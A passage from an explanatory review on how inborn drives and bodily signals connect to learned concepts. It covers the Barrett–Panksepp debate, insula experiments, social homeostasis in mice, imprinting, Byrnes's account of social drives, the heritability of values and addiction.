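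The anatomy fits Barrett's theory fairly well. Katsumi and colleagues describe direct connections from parts of the cortex to the hypothalamus and to the brainstem regions that regulate the organs. In scans of more than 500 people at rest, activity in these parts of the cortex rose and fell together with activity in two large overlapping networks, which Katsumi and colleagues interpret as the brain's system for allostasis. This is weaker evidence than Panksepp's, because regions can be active together for many reasons. The scans don't show that the networks control the body, let alone that they construct fear or anger.

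Barrett's supporters also question how reliable Panksepp's main method, electrical brain stimulation, is. The *Jaak Panksepp* notes on the website for Barrett's popular book *How Emotions Are Made* quote a warning that many animals show no specific behaviour when stimulated, however carefully researchers place the electrodes. Even in rats, which are more predictable than monkeys or people, the results vary a great deal. This variation doesn't refute the clear cases, but it makes it risky to infer a fixed list of emotions from a map of electrode sites.

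Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, objects to the list for another reason. An animal can run away automatically without an emotion, because it needs no intermediate state to work out what to do. Rolls classifies emotions by the reward or punishment involved, how it comes about and what the animal can do about it, which gives far more than seven emotions.

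### What both sides accept as inborn

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an emotion. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, quotes Barrett as saying that a growling dog almost certainly doesn't feel anger, because dogs lack the necessary human concepts. Berridge thinks emotional reactions can occur without any conscious feeling, even in people. In one experiment, people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their reported mood didn't change, but thirsty people poured and drank more of a fruit drink after the happy faces and less after the angry ones. The faces didn't have this effect on people who weren't thirsty. Binding could work the same way, with a need and a cue together changing what someone does before they feel anything different.

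The two sides agree on a good deal apart from the word "emotion". Both accept that animals are born with circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that regulate the body, and with pathways that connect these circuits to the cortex. Both regard pleasant and unpleasant states as basic and think that learning determines most of the particular things an animal fears or wants. Panksepp even wrote that the lack of inborn objects left "enormous latitude" for theories like Barrett's. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, add that both sides largely agree that emotions serve to produce the best reaction to a situation.

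Researchers disagree about how many kinds of good and bad state are inborn. Panksepp's evidence is stronger for a basic division into good and bad than for seven separate systems. He accepted that brain stimulation doesn't reveal exactly what an animal feels, and Davis and Montag say that nobody can yet be sure how many distinct basic feelings there are. Rats can tell stimulation of the hypothalamus from stimulation of the septum, but the two could differ in ways unrelated to emotion.

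A single inborn scale from good to bad, however, can't explain why a shortage of salt changed how rats responded to the salt lever but not the sugar lever. The need for salt must have its own route into behaviour, which means that the genome supplies several channels for bodily needs and learned concepts have to connect to the right one. This doesn't settle the argument about fear and anger, because Panksepp put hunger and thirst in a different category from the emotions. Barrett's theory could also accommodate the result, because the body has separate regulators for salt and sugar regardless of how the brain interprets them.

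### How the cortex acts on the body

The insula is a good place to look for the boundary between inborn and learned because it receives signals from the organs and, according to Barrett and Simmons, its front part sends out predictions about the body. Until recently, most of the evidence for these predictions came from scans and the arrangement of cell layers. Litvak, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed in mice that activity in the insula helps control blood sugar (*Insular cortex predictions regulate glucose homeostasis*).

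Researchers found a brief burst of activity in the insula just before a mouse began a meal. The body normally releases some insulin in anticipation of food, and this release depended on the burst. So did normal insulin release after the meal, control of blood glucose and fats, and liver signals that help process food.

Nothing from the meal had reached the blood when the burst occurred, so the burst must have depended on other information, such as the sight or smell of food. A mouse presumably has to learn much of this, since its genes can't contain information about a laboratory feeder. The cortex therefore learns which things satisfy the body's needs and also uses what it has learned to change the body in advance. The rest of the chain is inborn, because no mouse has to learn how to make insulin or what insulin does to glucose. If the cortex predicted a meal that never came, the extra insulin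 would tend to lower blood glucose, and the older regulators would have to correct this.

The best evidence about the human insula comes from patients with epilepsy, whose surgeons place electrodes in the brain to find where seizures begin. *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping* (Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues, 2026) reports on 87 such patients at Stanford. The researchers stimulated the insula in 50 of the patients and asked them what they felt. To guard against suggestion, they included sham trials with no current. They counted a sensation only if it never occurred in the sham trials, came back when they stimulated the same place again, and grew stronger with more current.

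Their results divide the insula into four regions:

| Region | What patients reported | Sites with no response |
|---|---|---|
| Upper back | Pain, heat and touch, usually in one part of the body | 30% |
| Lower back | Mainly touch, often across several parts of the body | 42% |
| Middle front | Nausea, waves of energy in the chest, belly or throat, and anxiety | 60% |
| Far front | Almost nothing | 87% |

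Electrical stimulation of the insula caused anxiety in only five patients, and only towards the front. Those patients scored higher than the others on a questionnaire about everyday anxiety, so the current may have triggered anxiety they were already prone to. Stimulating the back of the insula caused some patients clearly unpleasant pain, but no anxiety. This suggests that the signal of a bodily problem and the anxious response to it are at least partly separate.

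To find out how the regions affect one another, Parvizi and colleagues delivered single pulses at one site and recorded how strong and consistent the response was at others. Signals travelled in both directions, but the far front influenced the other three regions more than they influenced it. On the researchers' scale, its effect on the lower back was 0.45, compared with 0.27 in the opposite direction, and its effect on the middle front was 0.53, compared with 0.43. The far front also had strong connections with the prefrontal cortex and became active when patients noticed a rare event that required them to change what they were doing.

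Barrett and Simmons's theory would lead us to expect this arrangement, in which a region at the front sends out more than it receives. But a pulse shows only that one region can affect another, not that the signals they normally exchange are predictions. Parvizi and colleagues also point out that the current spreads, so a sensation may arise some distance from the electrode.

Surgeons who stimulate the far front of the cortex produce no sensation, and this weakens one of Panksepp's arguments. He reasoned that feelings must arise below the cortex because stimulating areas there produces strong reward and punishment with little current, while stimulating the cortex produces hardly any. But a region can strongly influence others even if stimulating it produces no sensation. Parvizi and colleagues suggest that such a region may contribute through activity spread across a large network, which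 a current at one site wouldn't reproduce.

*Separating Subjective from Objective Food Value in the Human Insula* (Hébert-Seropian, Boucher and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from similar electrodes in eight patients who looked at pictures of food after a ten-hour fast and again after breakfast. Around 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the insula responded more strongly when the patients were full, which the researchers hadn't expected. At around 400 milliseconds, it responded more strongly when they were hungry. Some activity followed the food's nutritional content and was largely unrelated to how appetising the patients found it. This may mean that the insula has learned something about what foods do to the body that people aren't aware of. But the researchers held the patients' ratings constant when they looked for effects of nutrition, which would itself tend to make that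 activity look unrelated to the ratings. They also describe the study as exploratory.

### How a faster heartbeat affects behaviour

The body's influence on the brain is harder to isolate, because most ways of changing the heart rate, including drugs and vagus nerve stimulation, also affect the brain more directly. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues found a way to act only on the heart (*Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, 2023). They used a virus to give the heart muscle cells of mice a light-sensitive protein, then fitted the mice with small vests that shone light through the chest. Each pulse of light triggered a heartbeat. They could raise the rate to 900 beats a minute, in half-second bursts with 1.5 seconds between them.

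The fast heartbeat didn't seem unpleasant in itself. When it came on only at one end of a box, the mice spent as much time there as at the other end. But in a raised maze with exposed and enclosed arms, they spent less time in the exposed arms than control mice did. They also avoided the centre of an open arena. Pacing the heart at 660 beats a minute, within the normal range for a mouse, had no such effect.

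In another test, thirsty mice pressed a lever for water. The fast heartbeat made no difference while pressing was safe. When one press in ten brought a mild shock instead of water, the mice with a fast heartbeat slowed down, and three out of eight never finished the session. The control mice, whose heartbeat was normal, carried on almost as before and cut back only when the risk of a shock rose to three in ten.

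Hsueh and colleagues then silenced the back of the insula while the heart was beating fast. All six mice finished the test with shocks, compared with one of six in a control group. These six mice still pressed more slowly than when there was no risk, so some of their caution remained. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex had no effect. Silencing the insula without the fast heartbeat didn't make mice bolder, which suggests the insula was passing on the effect of the heartbeat rather than producing anxiety in general.

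This is good evidence for the last step in Kulveit's lion example, in which the brain senses a change in the body and the change becomes part of how it treats the scene. The mice didn't avoid a fast heartbeat in the box, so it doesn't always signal that something is bad. Its effect depended on the context, and in the lever test the mice had to learn about the danger. Barrett's theory predicts this dependence, but Panksepp's could also fit it if a racing heart makes an inborn fear system easier to trigger.

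Animals can even learn a new meaning for a bodily state. Puaud, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Internal States to Guide Behavior*, gave rats either a drug that produces a state resembling anxiety or a harmless injection. Which injection a rat got determined which of two levers gave food that day. The rats learned to choose the correct lever from how the injection made them feel, and they did so as well as other rats that could see a light above the correct lever. Some rats also learned to do this with a drug that speeds up the heart, though the researchers stopped this part early because of a suspected side effect.

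After the final test, a gene linked to changes in brain cells was more active at the front of the insula in rats that had used the anxiety-like state to choose a lever, but not in rats that had only received the drug. The groups were small, and the result doesn't show that the rats needed the front of the insula for the task. The rats' behaviour is more informative, because it shows that a state that normally goes with danger had become a sign of where to find food.

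### Feelings without an insula

Davis and Montag describe a man known as Patient B, who apparently still had a full range of appropriate emotions after a brain infection entirely destroyed his insula on both sides, along with his amygdala and hippocampus. The infection also damaged his anterior cingulate cortex and parts of his temporal and orbitofrontal cortex. The evidence for his emotions came from strangers, Antonio Damasio and colleagues, who studied him, psychological assessments, and a questionnaire his wife filled in. If bodily signals became feelings in the insula, losing it should have greatly reduced his emotions.

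The case shows that a person can have feelings without an insula, and it fits Panksepp's view that feelings begin lower in the brain. But one patient can't show how a healthy brain works, since other regions may have taken over the insula's role. Puaud and colleagues cite patients with insula damage who could no longer report internal states or urges, and others who made worse decisions. Perhaps people without an insula still have feelings but have more trouble using them as information.

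Damasio suggested that when an option has turned out badly before, thinking of it again sets off a faint version of the earlier bodily reaction, which steers the person away. He called these learned reactions somatic markers. If he is right, this form of binding works for abstract choices, such as investments, as well as for food.

The best-known evidence comes from a card game, the Iowa gambling task. Players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay well but lose money in the long run, and the other two pay less but make money overall. In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing from the bad decks, apparently before they could explain what was wrong with them. Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex didn't show this reaction and kept choosing badly.

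Later work gave other explanations for each part of this result. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better. So the sweating might reflect what players knew instead of guiding them before they knew it. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks begin with a run of wins. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with the same kind of damage chose about as well as healthy people. The original patients may have had trouble giving up an early preference rather than sensing their bodies.

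People whose autonomic nerves have failed provide an even more direct test, because their bodies can hardly produce these reactions. Some of them have still learned to choose the good decks. Damasio's theory allows for this because it holds that the brain can also simulate a bodily reaction without involving the body. Parvizi and colleagues think the connections between the prefrontal cortex and the front of the insula might make this simulation possible. But if a simulated reaction is enough, these people's good choices can't count against the theory. Testing it would require detecting the simulation independently of the choices it is supposed to explain.

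### The trouble with counting heartbeats

Many human studies avoid these difficulties by asking whether people who sense their bodies better also feel emotions more strongly. The usual test is to have people count their heartbeats for a set time without touching their pulse, then compare the count with a recording:

score = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| ÷ recorded beats

Someone who can't feel their heartbeat and counts seconds instead would report 60 beats in a minute. If their heart actually beat 72 times, they would score 0.83 out of 1. Someone who knows their usual pulse could score even higher. Savickaite, Li and Nagai (2026), in *Beyond heartbeats*, warn that such strategies, along with attention, expectations and anxiety, can distort the results. The test also covers only the heart, and a person who can't feel their heartbeat may be very aware of their stomach.

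Questionnaires measure what people believe about their own sensitivity to bodily signals. Feldman and colleagues report that these beliefs often have little to do with how people perform on tests, although both are related to some aspects of emotion. They add that few researchers have changed people's bodily signals and measured the effect on how those people felt.

Research on autism shows how easily these measures can mislead. Several studies have found that autistic people are worse at sensing their bodies, but Savickaite and colleagues cite evidence that the difference is due to alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing one's emotions, which is common in autistic people. In another study, autistic children were less accurate than other children at sensing their heartbeats, but there was no such difference among adults. A correlation between heartbeat scores and emotion is therefore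 weak evidence that bodily signals give learned concepts their value. The mouse experiments are much better evidence, even though mice can't report what they feel.

### Do bodily signals anchor the cortex?

The body and the cortex influence each other. A heartbeat can make a mouse more cautious, and a burst of activity in its insula can change its insulin level. Because learned predictions help produce the bodily states that the cortex then senses, bodily sensation is a less secure anchor for the cortex than Kulveit's proposal might suggest. Feldman and colleagues suggest that people's sense of their bodies may depend more on prediction, and less on actual changes, than sight or hearing does.

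But the two directions differ in what learning can change. The cortex can prepare for a meal, and a rat can learn that an anxious state means food is behind the left lever. None of these experiments shows learning changing which glucose levels the pancreas responds to, or making a shortage of salt good for a rat. Inborn machinery outside the cortex, much of it outside the brain, sets those limits and keeps responding to what happens in the body after the cortex has made its prediction. If bodily signals do anchor the cortex, it is because this machinery eventually corrects the cortex's mistakes, not because the cortex always senses the body accurately.

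For hunger and thirst, this correction usually comes within hours. Fear is corrected less reliably. A mouse that avoids the exposed arms of a maze because its heart is racing never finds out whether they were safe, and nothing in its body will correct any mistake.

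## Can bodily signals explain why people care about each other?

Kulveit's proposal suits hunger well because the body's glucose can run low, but a child's hunger doesn't deplete anything in its mother's body. A programmer can make one simulated agent's needs count in another's, but genes can't connect a child's blood sugar to its mother's hypothalamus. Kulveit still claims that interoception lets the genome point to love for family "relatively easily". Turner doubted this but added that family may not be the hardest case, since relatives are usually close enough to see and hear.

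Caring about others includes several things that may need different explanations. Animals want company and become attached to particular individuals, and some seem to want others to be well. People also hold moral principles that cover strangers they will never meet. The evidence that inborn circuits explain these things gets weaker in roughly that order.

### A need for company

The brain seems to track how much company an animal has had, even though company, unlike food or water, isn't stored in the body. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from the sisters they lived with, then measured how much time they spent interacting when they met again. Longer separations led to more contact, up to a limit at about five days. After five days alone, an hour together was enough to satisfy the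 need. Liu and colleagues call this social homeostasis because hunger and thirst also grow with deprivation and fade once the animal has had enough.

Researchers recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus. Some neurons there were active while a mouse was alone, went quiet soon after a companion arrived, and became active again when the researchers removed the companion. Other neurons did the reverse. Neither group responded to a lack of food or to physical restraint.

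When the researchers switched on the isolation neurons in mice that always had company, the mice interacted more. They also avoided the chamber where this happened, so the activity seems unpleasant. When the researchers silenced these neurons, mice sought less contact after isolation. The reunion neurons connect directly to the isolation neurons and mostly inhibit them. Switching on the reunion neurons made isolated mice seek less contact, and mice preferred the chamber where the researchers switched these neurons on.

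These results partly address the objection that a prior against being alone is circular, because researchers can now measure and change the need for company separately from the behaviour, at least in mice.

Liu and colleagues also studied how a mouse can tell that it is alone. Some mice spent three days behind a perforated divider, where they could hear and smell their sisters but not touch them. Afterwards they sought about as much contact as mice that had lived entirely alone. Blind and sighted mice behaved alike. But mice given a drug that dulls the nerves for touch took longer to satisfy their need for contact.

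After a day alone, mice preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one. Thirty trips through the cloth tunnel, but not the bare one, reduced how much contact they sought afterwards. The cloth quietened more than 90 per cent of the 15 recorded isolation neurons and excited about 35 per cent of the 27 recorded reunion neurons.

Liu and colleagues infer that isolated mice wanted touch rather than warmth or shelter, because isolation made them cross the cloth tunnel more often without making them spend relatively longer in it. Other bodies are warm, so temperature regulation could still be one reason mice huddle.

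Isolation also activated neurons that produce oxytocin, a hormone known for its role in social bonding. Stimulating these neurons while a mouse was alone increased the contact it sought later, and blocking oxytocin's receptors during isolation reduced that contact. So here oxytocin helped build up the need for company, rather than only making company pleasant.

Touch comes from the skin and isn't strictly interoception, but it enters the brain at equally predictable places. Reunion activated part of the parabrachial nucleus, the relay that also passes on the illness signal in taste aversion. The need for company also competes with hunger, since stimulating the isolation neurons' connections to an area that controls appetite made mice eat less. These findings fit Kulveit's proposal well, but they only explain why a mouse wants company. They don't explain why it would want its companion to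 be well, since a cloth tunnel, which has no welfare, partly satisfied the same need.

### How a chick learns whom to follow

Attachment to one individual requires the brain to learn what that individual looks like. Imprinting in chicks is the clearest example, because researchers can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches.

*Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato, 2005) tested 765 chicks hatched in darkness. Each chick spent one six-minute session on a runway with a different animation of 13 points of light at each end. In one animation, the points followed the joints of a walking hen. The chicks spent more time near this hen than near points that moved at random or rotated together like a solid object. But they showed no preference for the hen over a version with the points in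 the wrong places, or over a walking cat, a potential predator. They seem to be born with a preference for anything that moves like a vertebrate rather than for hens in particular.

Chicks learn the details afterwards. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, Wood and Wood (2015) raised ten chicks in chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen. For the first week, each chick saw its object in only three views, 15 degrees apart, which alternated once a second. In the second week, each chick had 189 trials in which it could stay near its own object, usually shown from a new angle, or near an unfamiliar object shown from the front. The chicks spent more time with their own object on 59 per cent of the trials with new angles, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The preference was modest, but simple similarity between the images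 couldn't explain it, so the chicks had apparently learned something about the object's shape.

The inborn preference and the learning depend on different parts of the brain. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes chicks that spent 200 minutes with the stuffed skin of one jungle fowl and could then tell it from another jungle fowl. Chicks couldn't do this if researchers had first removed a region of the forebrain called the IMM. But the inborn preference survives damage to the IMM, according to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*. McCabe favours a two-process theory, in which the inborn preference draws the chick towards living things and a separate system learns the features of whatever the chick encounters.

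In nature this is nearly always the mother, so the genes don't need to encode what she looks like. Chicks also imprint on plastic cylinders and pictures on screens, so the inborn preference isn't essential. But *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports that they become more attached to objects they were already inclined to approach.

Imprinting is a demonstrated case of binding, in which a learned concept of one individual comes to activate an inborn drive to stay close. Turner was right that the drive starts from features the eyes pick up directly. But the chick eventually recognises its object from new angles, which no simple detector in the eye could do. Imprinting supports Kulveit's general claim that genes don't have to find a concept to attach a drive to it. It gives less support to the claim about interoception, because most of the information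 comes through the eyes. It also doesn't show that the chick cares how its mother is doing, since staying close keeps the chick itself safe.

Human newborns pay particular attention to face-like patterns. Researchers discovered this after finding a similar preference in chicks. Looking at faces could help a baby learn whom to become attached to, though it isn't yet attachment.

### Could a crude detector find more abstract concepts?

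Jacob Cannell, who brought up imprinting in the discussion under Turner's essay, thinks something similar explains much more of human motivation. In this account, called proxy matching, the genome supplies a simple circuit that tends to be active at the same time as a particular learned concept. The circuit only has to match that concept better than it matches others during some early period, without capturing everything an adult knows about it. After that, the learned concept gradually takes over.

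Cannell suggests that inborn detectors for the human form trigger sexual attraction, while another circuit suppresses attraction to the people who were most familiar in childhood, usually close relatives. This would explain why people can find even pictures attractive, and why relatives who grew up apart may lack this inhibition. For love of family, Cannell suggests that the brain estimates kinship from how much of the cortex it devotes to modelling someone, since people generally know their relatives best.

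Turner didn't think this showed that the genome could reliably locate learned concepts. Cannell replied that the method is only reliable when the early environment is reasonably normal. That is a fair description of imprinting. The suggestion about family is much more speculative, because Cannell doesn't identify a circuit that could measure how much of the cortex represents a given person. Familiarity also can't be the whole explanation, since someone may know a bullying boss or a rival very well without loving them.

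### How another person's feelings could matter

Byrnes has tried to explain concern for another person's welfare itself, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). Suppose Maria sees that her friend Tom is miserable. In Byrnes's account, her brain does the following:

1. Inborn detectors in her brainstem respond to Tom's face or voice. They switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that means she is thinking about another person. With experience, merely thinking of Tom can switch it on too.
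2. For a fraction of a second, this signal turns her attention away from her own body. The part of her cortex that models bodily feelings no longer has to match what her body is doing, so it settles on whatever fits the rest of her thoughts. She is thinking about Tom, so it settles on misery.
3. A predictor that learned from Maria's own experience to connect this pattern with displeasure now responds to it. The steering subsystem receives a forecast of displeasure along with the signal that she is thinking about another person. The combination indicates that this person seems unhappy.
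4. A fixed rule turns this into valence. If her brain classes Tom as a friend, his misery feels bad to her and his happiness feels good. If it classes him as an enemy, the signs are reversed, and she feels spite. The effect is stronger if dealing with Tom seems important to her.

Tom's misery doesn't harm Maria's body, so the predictor should soon learn to stop responding to the pattern when it comes from Tom. Byrnes suggests that the brain prevents this by letting the predictor learn only while Maria is paying attention to her own body.

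If this is right, genes don't need to supply a bodily variable for another person's welfare, because the brain represents what other people feel with patterns it learned from its own feelings. This would also limit what inborn social drives can respond to. If Maria imagines Tom looking at a saxophone, her steering subsystem can respond only to how Tom seems to feel, because it has no concept of saxophones.

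In Kulveit's example of the lion, the body reacts and the brain then senses the reaction. Maria's body doesn't have to react to Tom at all, and her brain briefly ignores what her body is doing, because her bodily signals trained the predictor earlier. At a 2025 workshop held by the National Academies, the psychologist Claus Lamm said that researchers tend to define empathy as feeling another person's emotional state. Byrnes's account doesn't require empathy in this sense, only a brief association between Tom and misery.

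Byrnes is very confident about the inborn detectors and trained predictors, fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings, and much less sure about the rule that produces compassion and spite. Nobody has found the whole circuit. Byrnes guesses that the signal for thinking about another person is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, where Liu and colleagues found the neurons they linked to loneliness. But Byrnes thinks loneliness has its own circuit, so their results don't confirm the account of compassion.

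Byrnes cites a more relevant experiment, in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only those they felt friendly towards. The theory would predict this, although Byrnes accepts a simpler explanation, that rats may just find the sound of a happy rat rewarding. Byrnes suggests looking for the proposed signal directly by finding an inborn face detector and studying each place its output goes.

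### From sympathy to moral principles

Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want others to like them. Eye contact triggers it strongly, and a person who makes eye contact with Maria is usually thinking about her. Many of the feelings her circuit responds to are therefore feelings about her, and she comes to want people to feel good when they think of her. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

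| | The other person isn't thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

The balance between wanting other people's approval and wanting them to be happy can differ from person to person, even if everyone has the same circuit. For example, if someone barely notices people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact, their circuit would mostly be active when others were thinking about them. They would then develop a stronger wish for approval than for other people's happiness.

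Sympathy doesn't automatically lead to kindness, because Maria can relieve her discomfort either by helping Tom or by looking away. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people don't always look away, and suggests that anxiety, love and the pleasure of imagining that others will admire their compassion are part of the reason.

In Byrnes's account, moral principles come from the same rewards. When a person considers a principle, some thoughts seem good and others bad, largely because of sympathy and approval. The idea that no creature should suffer is appealing because imagining one suffering is unpleasant. The two rewards can also conflict. Sympathy alone might lead someone to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, but Byrnes thinks the wish for approval usually prevents this.

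This explanation is much more speculative than the account of imprinting, and no experiment has traced a moral principle to such a circuit. A reader of *Social drives 2* also objected that approval can explain why people keep enforcing an existing norm, but not how they began to enforce it. Harm might explain how some norms began, but people also punish harmless offences, such as wearing unfashionable clothes. One reply suggested that social patterns first arise for other reasons and then reinforce themselves.

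In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) give culture a larger role in the explanation. They divide human values into values shared with other mammals, human thought, and thousands of years of social and cultural history. To describe the shared values, they use Panksepp's seven emotional systems. Two are especially relevant to attachment: CARE, which produces tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones, and PANIC/GRIEF, which produces distress at separation. The isolation neurons in mice are good evidence for something like PANIC/GRIEF, although Sarma and Hay associate that system mainly with other parts of the brain.

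They also think many conflicts between people's values may be shallower than they seem. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, the first may really want something spicy and the second may want noodles, so a Thai restaurant would please them both. They suggest that an AI that learns people's values by watching them could start from a rough model of mammalian values and so need fewer examples.

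The division is plausible, but it doesn't explain how its parts combine, for example how thought and culture could turn tenderness towards one's own children into a principle about strangers. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, add some specifically human elaborations of the inborn rewards, such as belonging to a group and giving gifts. They also see doubts about whether findings in psychology and biology replicate as a key obstacle to their approach.

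### Are values too heritable to be learned?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that theories of this kind leave too little to the genes. He was criticising shard theory, in which Turner and Quintin Pope, drawing heavily on Byrnes, argue that people learn their values with the help of fairly crude inborn rewards. Miller points out that many human values are heritable, and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise as people grow up. He argues that heritability should fall if genes only set up a simple reward system before birth and experience did the rest. Genetic differences also affect the structure of the whole brain, including the cortex.

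Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait comes from genetic differences:

heritability = variation due to genetic differences ÷ total variation

If scores on a compassion test have a variance of 100, and genetic differences account for 50 of it, the heritability is 0.5. This figure describes differences between people and doesn't explain how any of them became compassionate. The heritability of the number of legs people have is close to zero, even though genes build legs, because nearly everyone is born with two and the differences come mostly from accidents. An inborn concept of family that was identical in everyone would also have a heritability of zero. A reader of Miller's essay, *The heritability of human values*, agreed that human values are largely genetic but similarly objected that heritability couldn't support the essay's conclusions.

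Byrnes expects heritability to rise with age. If people are born with different rewards, they may need years to find the ideas and ways of life that suit them. A child with a sheltered upbringing might have inborn rewards that would make authoritarian politics appealing, but won't become an authoritarian before hearing the arguments for it. Some drives also change during development, as the sex drive does at puberty. Byrnes accepts that genes determine the large-scale wiring of the cortex. He thinks this wiring makes each region likely to learn certain kinds of pattern, but doesn't supply the patterns themselves.

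The mice show how a social trait can be heritable without depending on an inborn concept. Liu and colleagues tested six strains and found that isolation affected some much more than others. Genes could cause this difference by making the isolation neurons more active in some strains, without containing any description of a sister.

Miller also argues that genes never have to locate a concept in an adult brain, just as they never have to inspect an adult spine to build one. Natural selection keeps whichever genes produce an animal that behaves well enough, and many species reliably respond to kin, mates and predators. This is a good reason to expect more inborn structure than a few crude rewards. But another participant in the debate pointed out that selection explains why a trait evolved, not how it develops in each individual. Babies are born with a blink reflex, but not with an abstract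 fear of death or a desire for dollar bills. Something has to connect these learned ideas to inborn drives during a person's life, and we can't identify it from heritability.

Raising an animal without the relevant experience is a much better test. Vallortigara and colleagues used this method to find that chicks need no practice to prefer a walking hen. It would be unethical to raise children that way to find out whether they need experience to care about family or fairness.

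## How well does the arrangement work, and where does it fail?

Hunger, thirst and the need for company keep most people alive and among others, but whether the arrangement works well depends on what it should achieve. Natural selection produced the drives, so one standard is reproductive success. Another is whether people satisfy their drives, for example by eating enough to end their hunger. People probably care most about a third standard, whether they would endorse what their drives lead them to do if they thought it over.

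Whether contraception counts as a failure depends on the standard. A couple who could raise four children but use condoms and have one do badly by the standard of reproductive success. Their sex drives may still be well satisfied, because these respond to sex, not to the number of descendants. And if the couple wanted only one child, they are living as they would choose on reflection.

### Is contraception a failure for evolution?

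*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are a success even by evolution's standard. By its count, humans have more than 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical great ape species. It adds that if intelligence tended to turn animals against reproduction, we should find the ruins of other clever species that died out, and we don't. The lack of ruins is weak evidence, because there would also be none if no other species had ever become clever enough to build anything.

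One respondent objected that natural selection doesn't favour large populations. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring will spread, even if each copy also leaves every member of the species with slightly fewer and the species dies out as a result. A gene with the opposite effects will disappear, although it would have made the species more numerous. Selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals, and by this measure people who have fewer children than they could are failing. The essay's author replied that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans haven't failed on any reasonable measure.

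The two sides are partly measuring different things. The huge human population shows that people's motives, taken together, haven't stopped them from breeding, but not that individuals are trying to spread their genes. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* points out that people regularly trade off spreading their genes against other things they value. Another respondent expected evolution to correct the problem, since groups that want more children will replace groups that want fewer. But this would take generations and wouldn't change what anyone alive today wants.

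Kulveit claims that learned concepts come to serve inborn drives, so the fairest test of his proposal is whether an animal obtains what its drives respond to, rather than whether it reproduces successfully.

### Drugs that act on the circuit directly

An addictive drug can engage the brain's reward system without supplying anything the body needs. For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people start taking drugs for pleasure and keep taking them to avoid withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, accept that many people take drugs to avoid distress, but argue that pleasure and withdrawal leave much unexplained, because cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, nicotine isn't strongly pleasurable, and people relapse months after withdrawal has ended.

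Their own explanation uses the distinction between wanting and liking that they also applied to the salt experiment. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as babies do, so researchers can use these reactions to measure liking. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the striatum never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike the taste through taste aversion training. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued or ate more food without liking it any more than before.

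According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of susceptible people react more strongly to anything associated with the drug, and the change can last for years. Wanting then grows while liking stays the same or declines. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons gave them nothing and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

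In this kind of addiction, the arrangement fails by the standard of reflection, since people may sincerely want to stop and still feel intense urges to continue. It also fails by the standard of the drives, because the drug produces the signal of a reward without the food, water or company that normally comes with it. But taking a drug doesn't always lead to addiction. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4 per cent of people who take prescription opioids for pain develop a problem with them.

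The insula seems to matter for at least one addiction. In 2007 Nasir Naqvi, Antoine Bechara and colleagues studied smokers who had suffered brain damage. Among those who gave up smoking afterwards, 12 of the 13 with insula damage met a set of criteria that included not smoking again and feeling no urge to, compared with 4 of the 19 with damage elsewhere, according to Psychiatric Times. One patient said his body "forgot the urge to smoke", Discover reports.

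These numbers are small, and the comparison covers only people who quit, but later work supports the finding. *The insula in nicotine use disorder* describes a study of 156 smokers in hospital after a stroke, in which those with insula damage were more likely to stay off cigarettes for three months and had fewer cravings and withdrawal symptoms. *Disruption of Cigarette Smoking Addiction After Dorsal Striatum Damage* cites evidence that damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, can also end the habit.

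None of Naqvi's patients with insula damage lost the urge to eat or the pleasure of eating. When researchers switched off the insula in rats, the animals sought less nicotine but behaved normally towards food. Naqvi suspects that addiction changes the insula so that smoking feels like a bodily need. If so, a learned need may depend on the cortex's model of the body in a way that hunger doesn't, presumably because hunger has its own inborn ways of driving behaviour. This supports Kulveit's view that bodily signals make learned things motivating, but also suggests that the insula isn't essential for the oldest drives.

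### Triggers stronger than any our ancestors met

A drive can also mislead an animal without having been tampered with. Some birds will try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own, because their inborn preference for larger eggs has no upper limit. Ultra-processed food may mislead people in a similar way.

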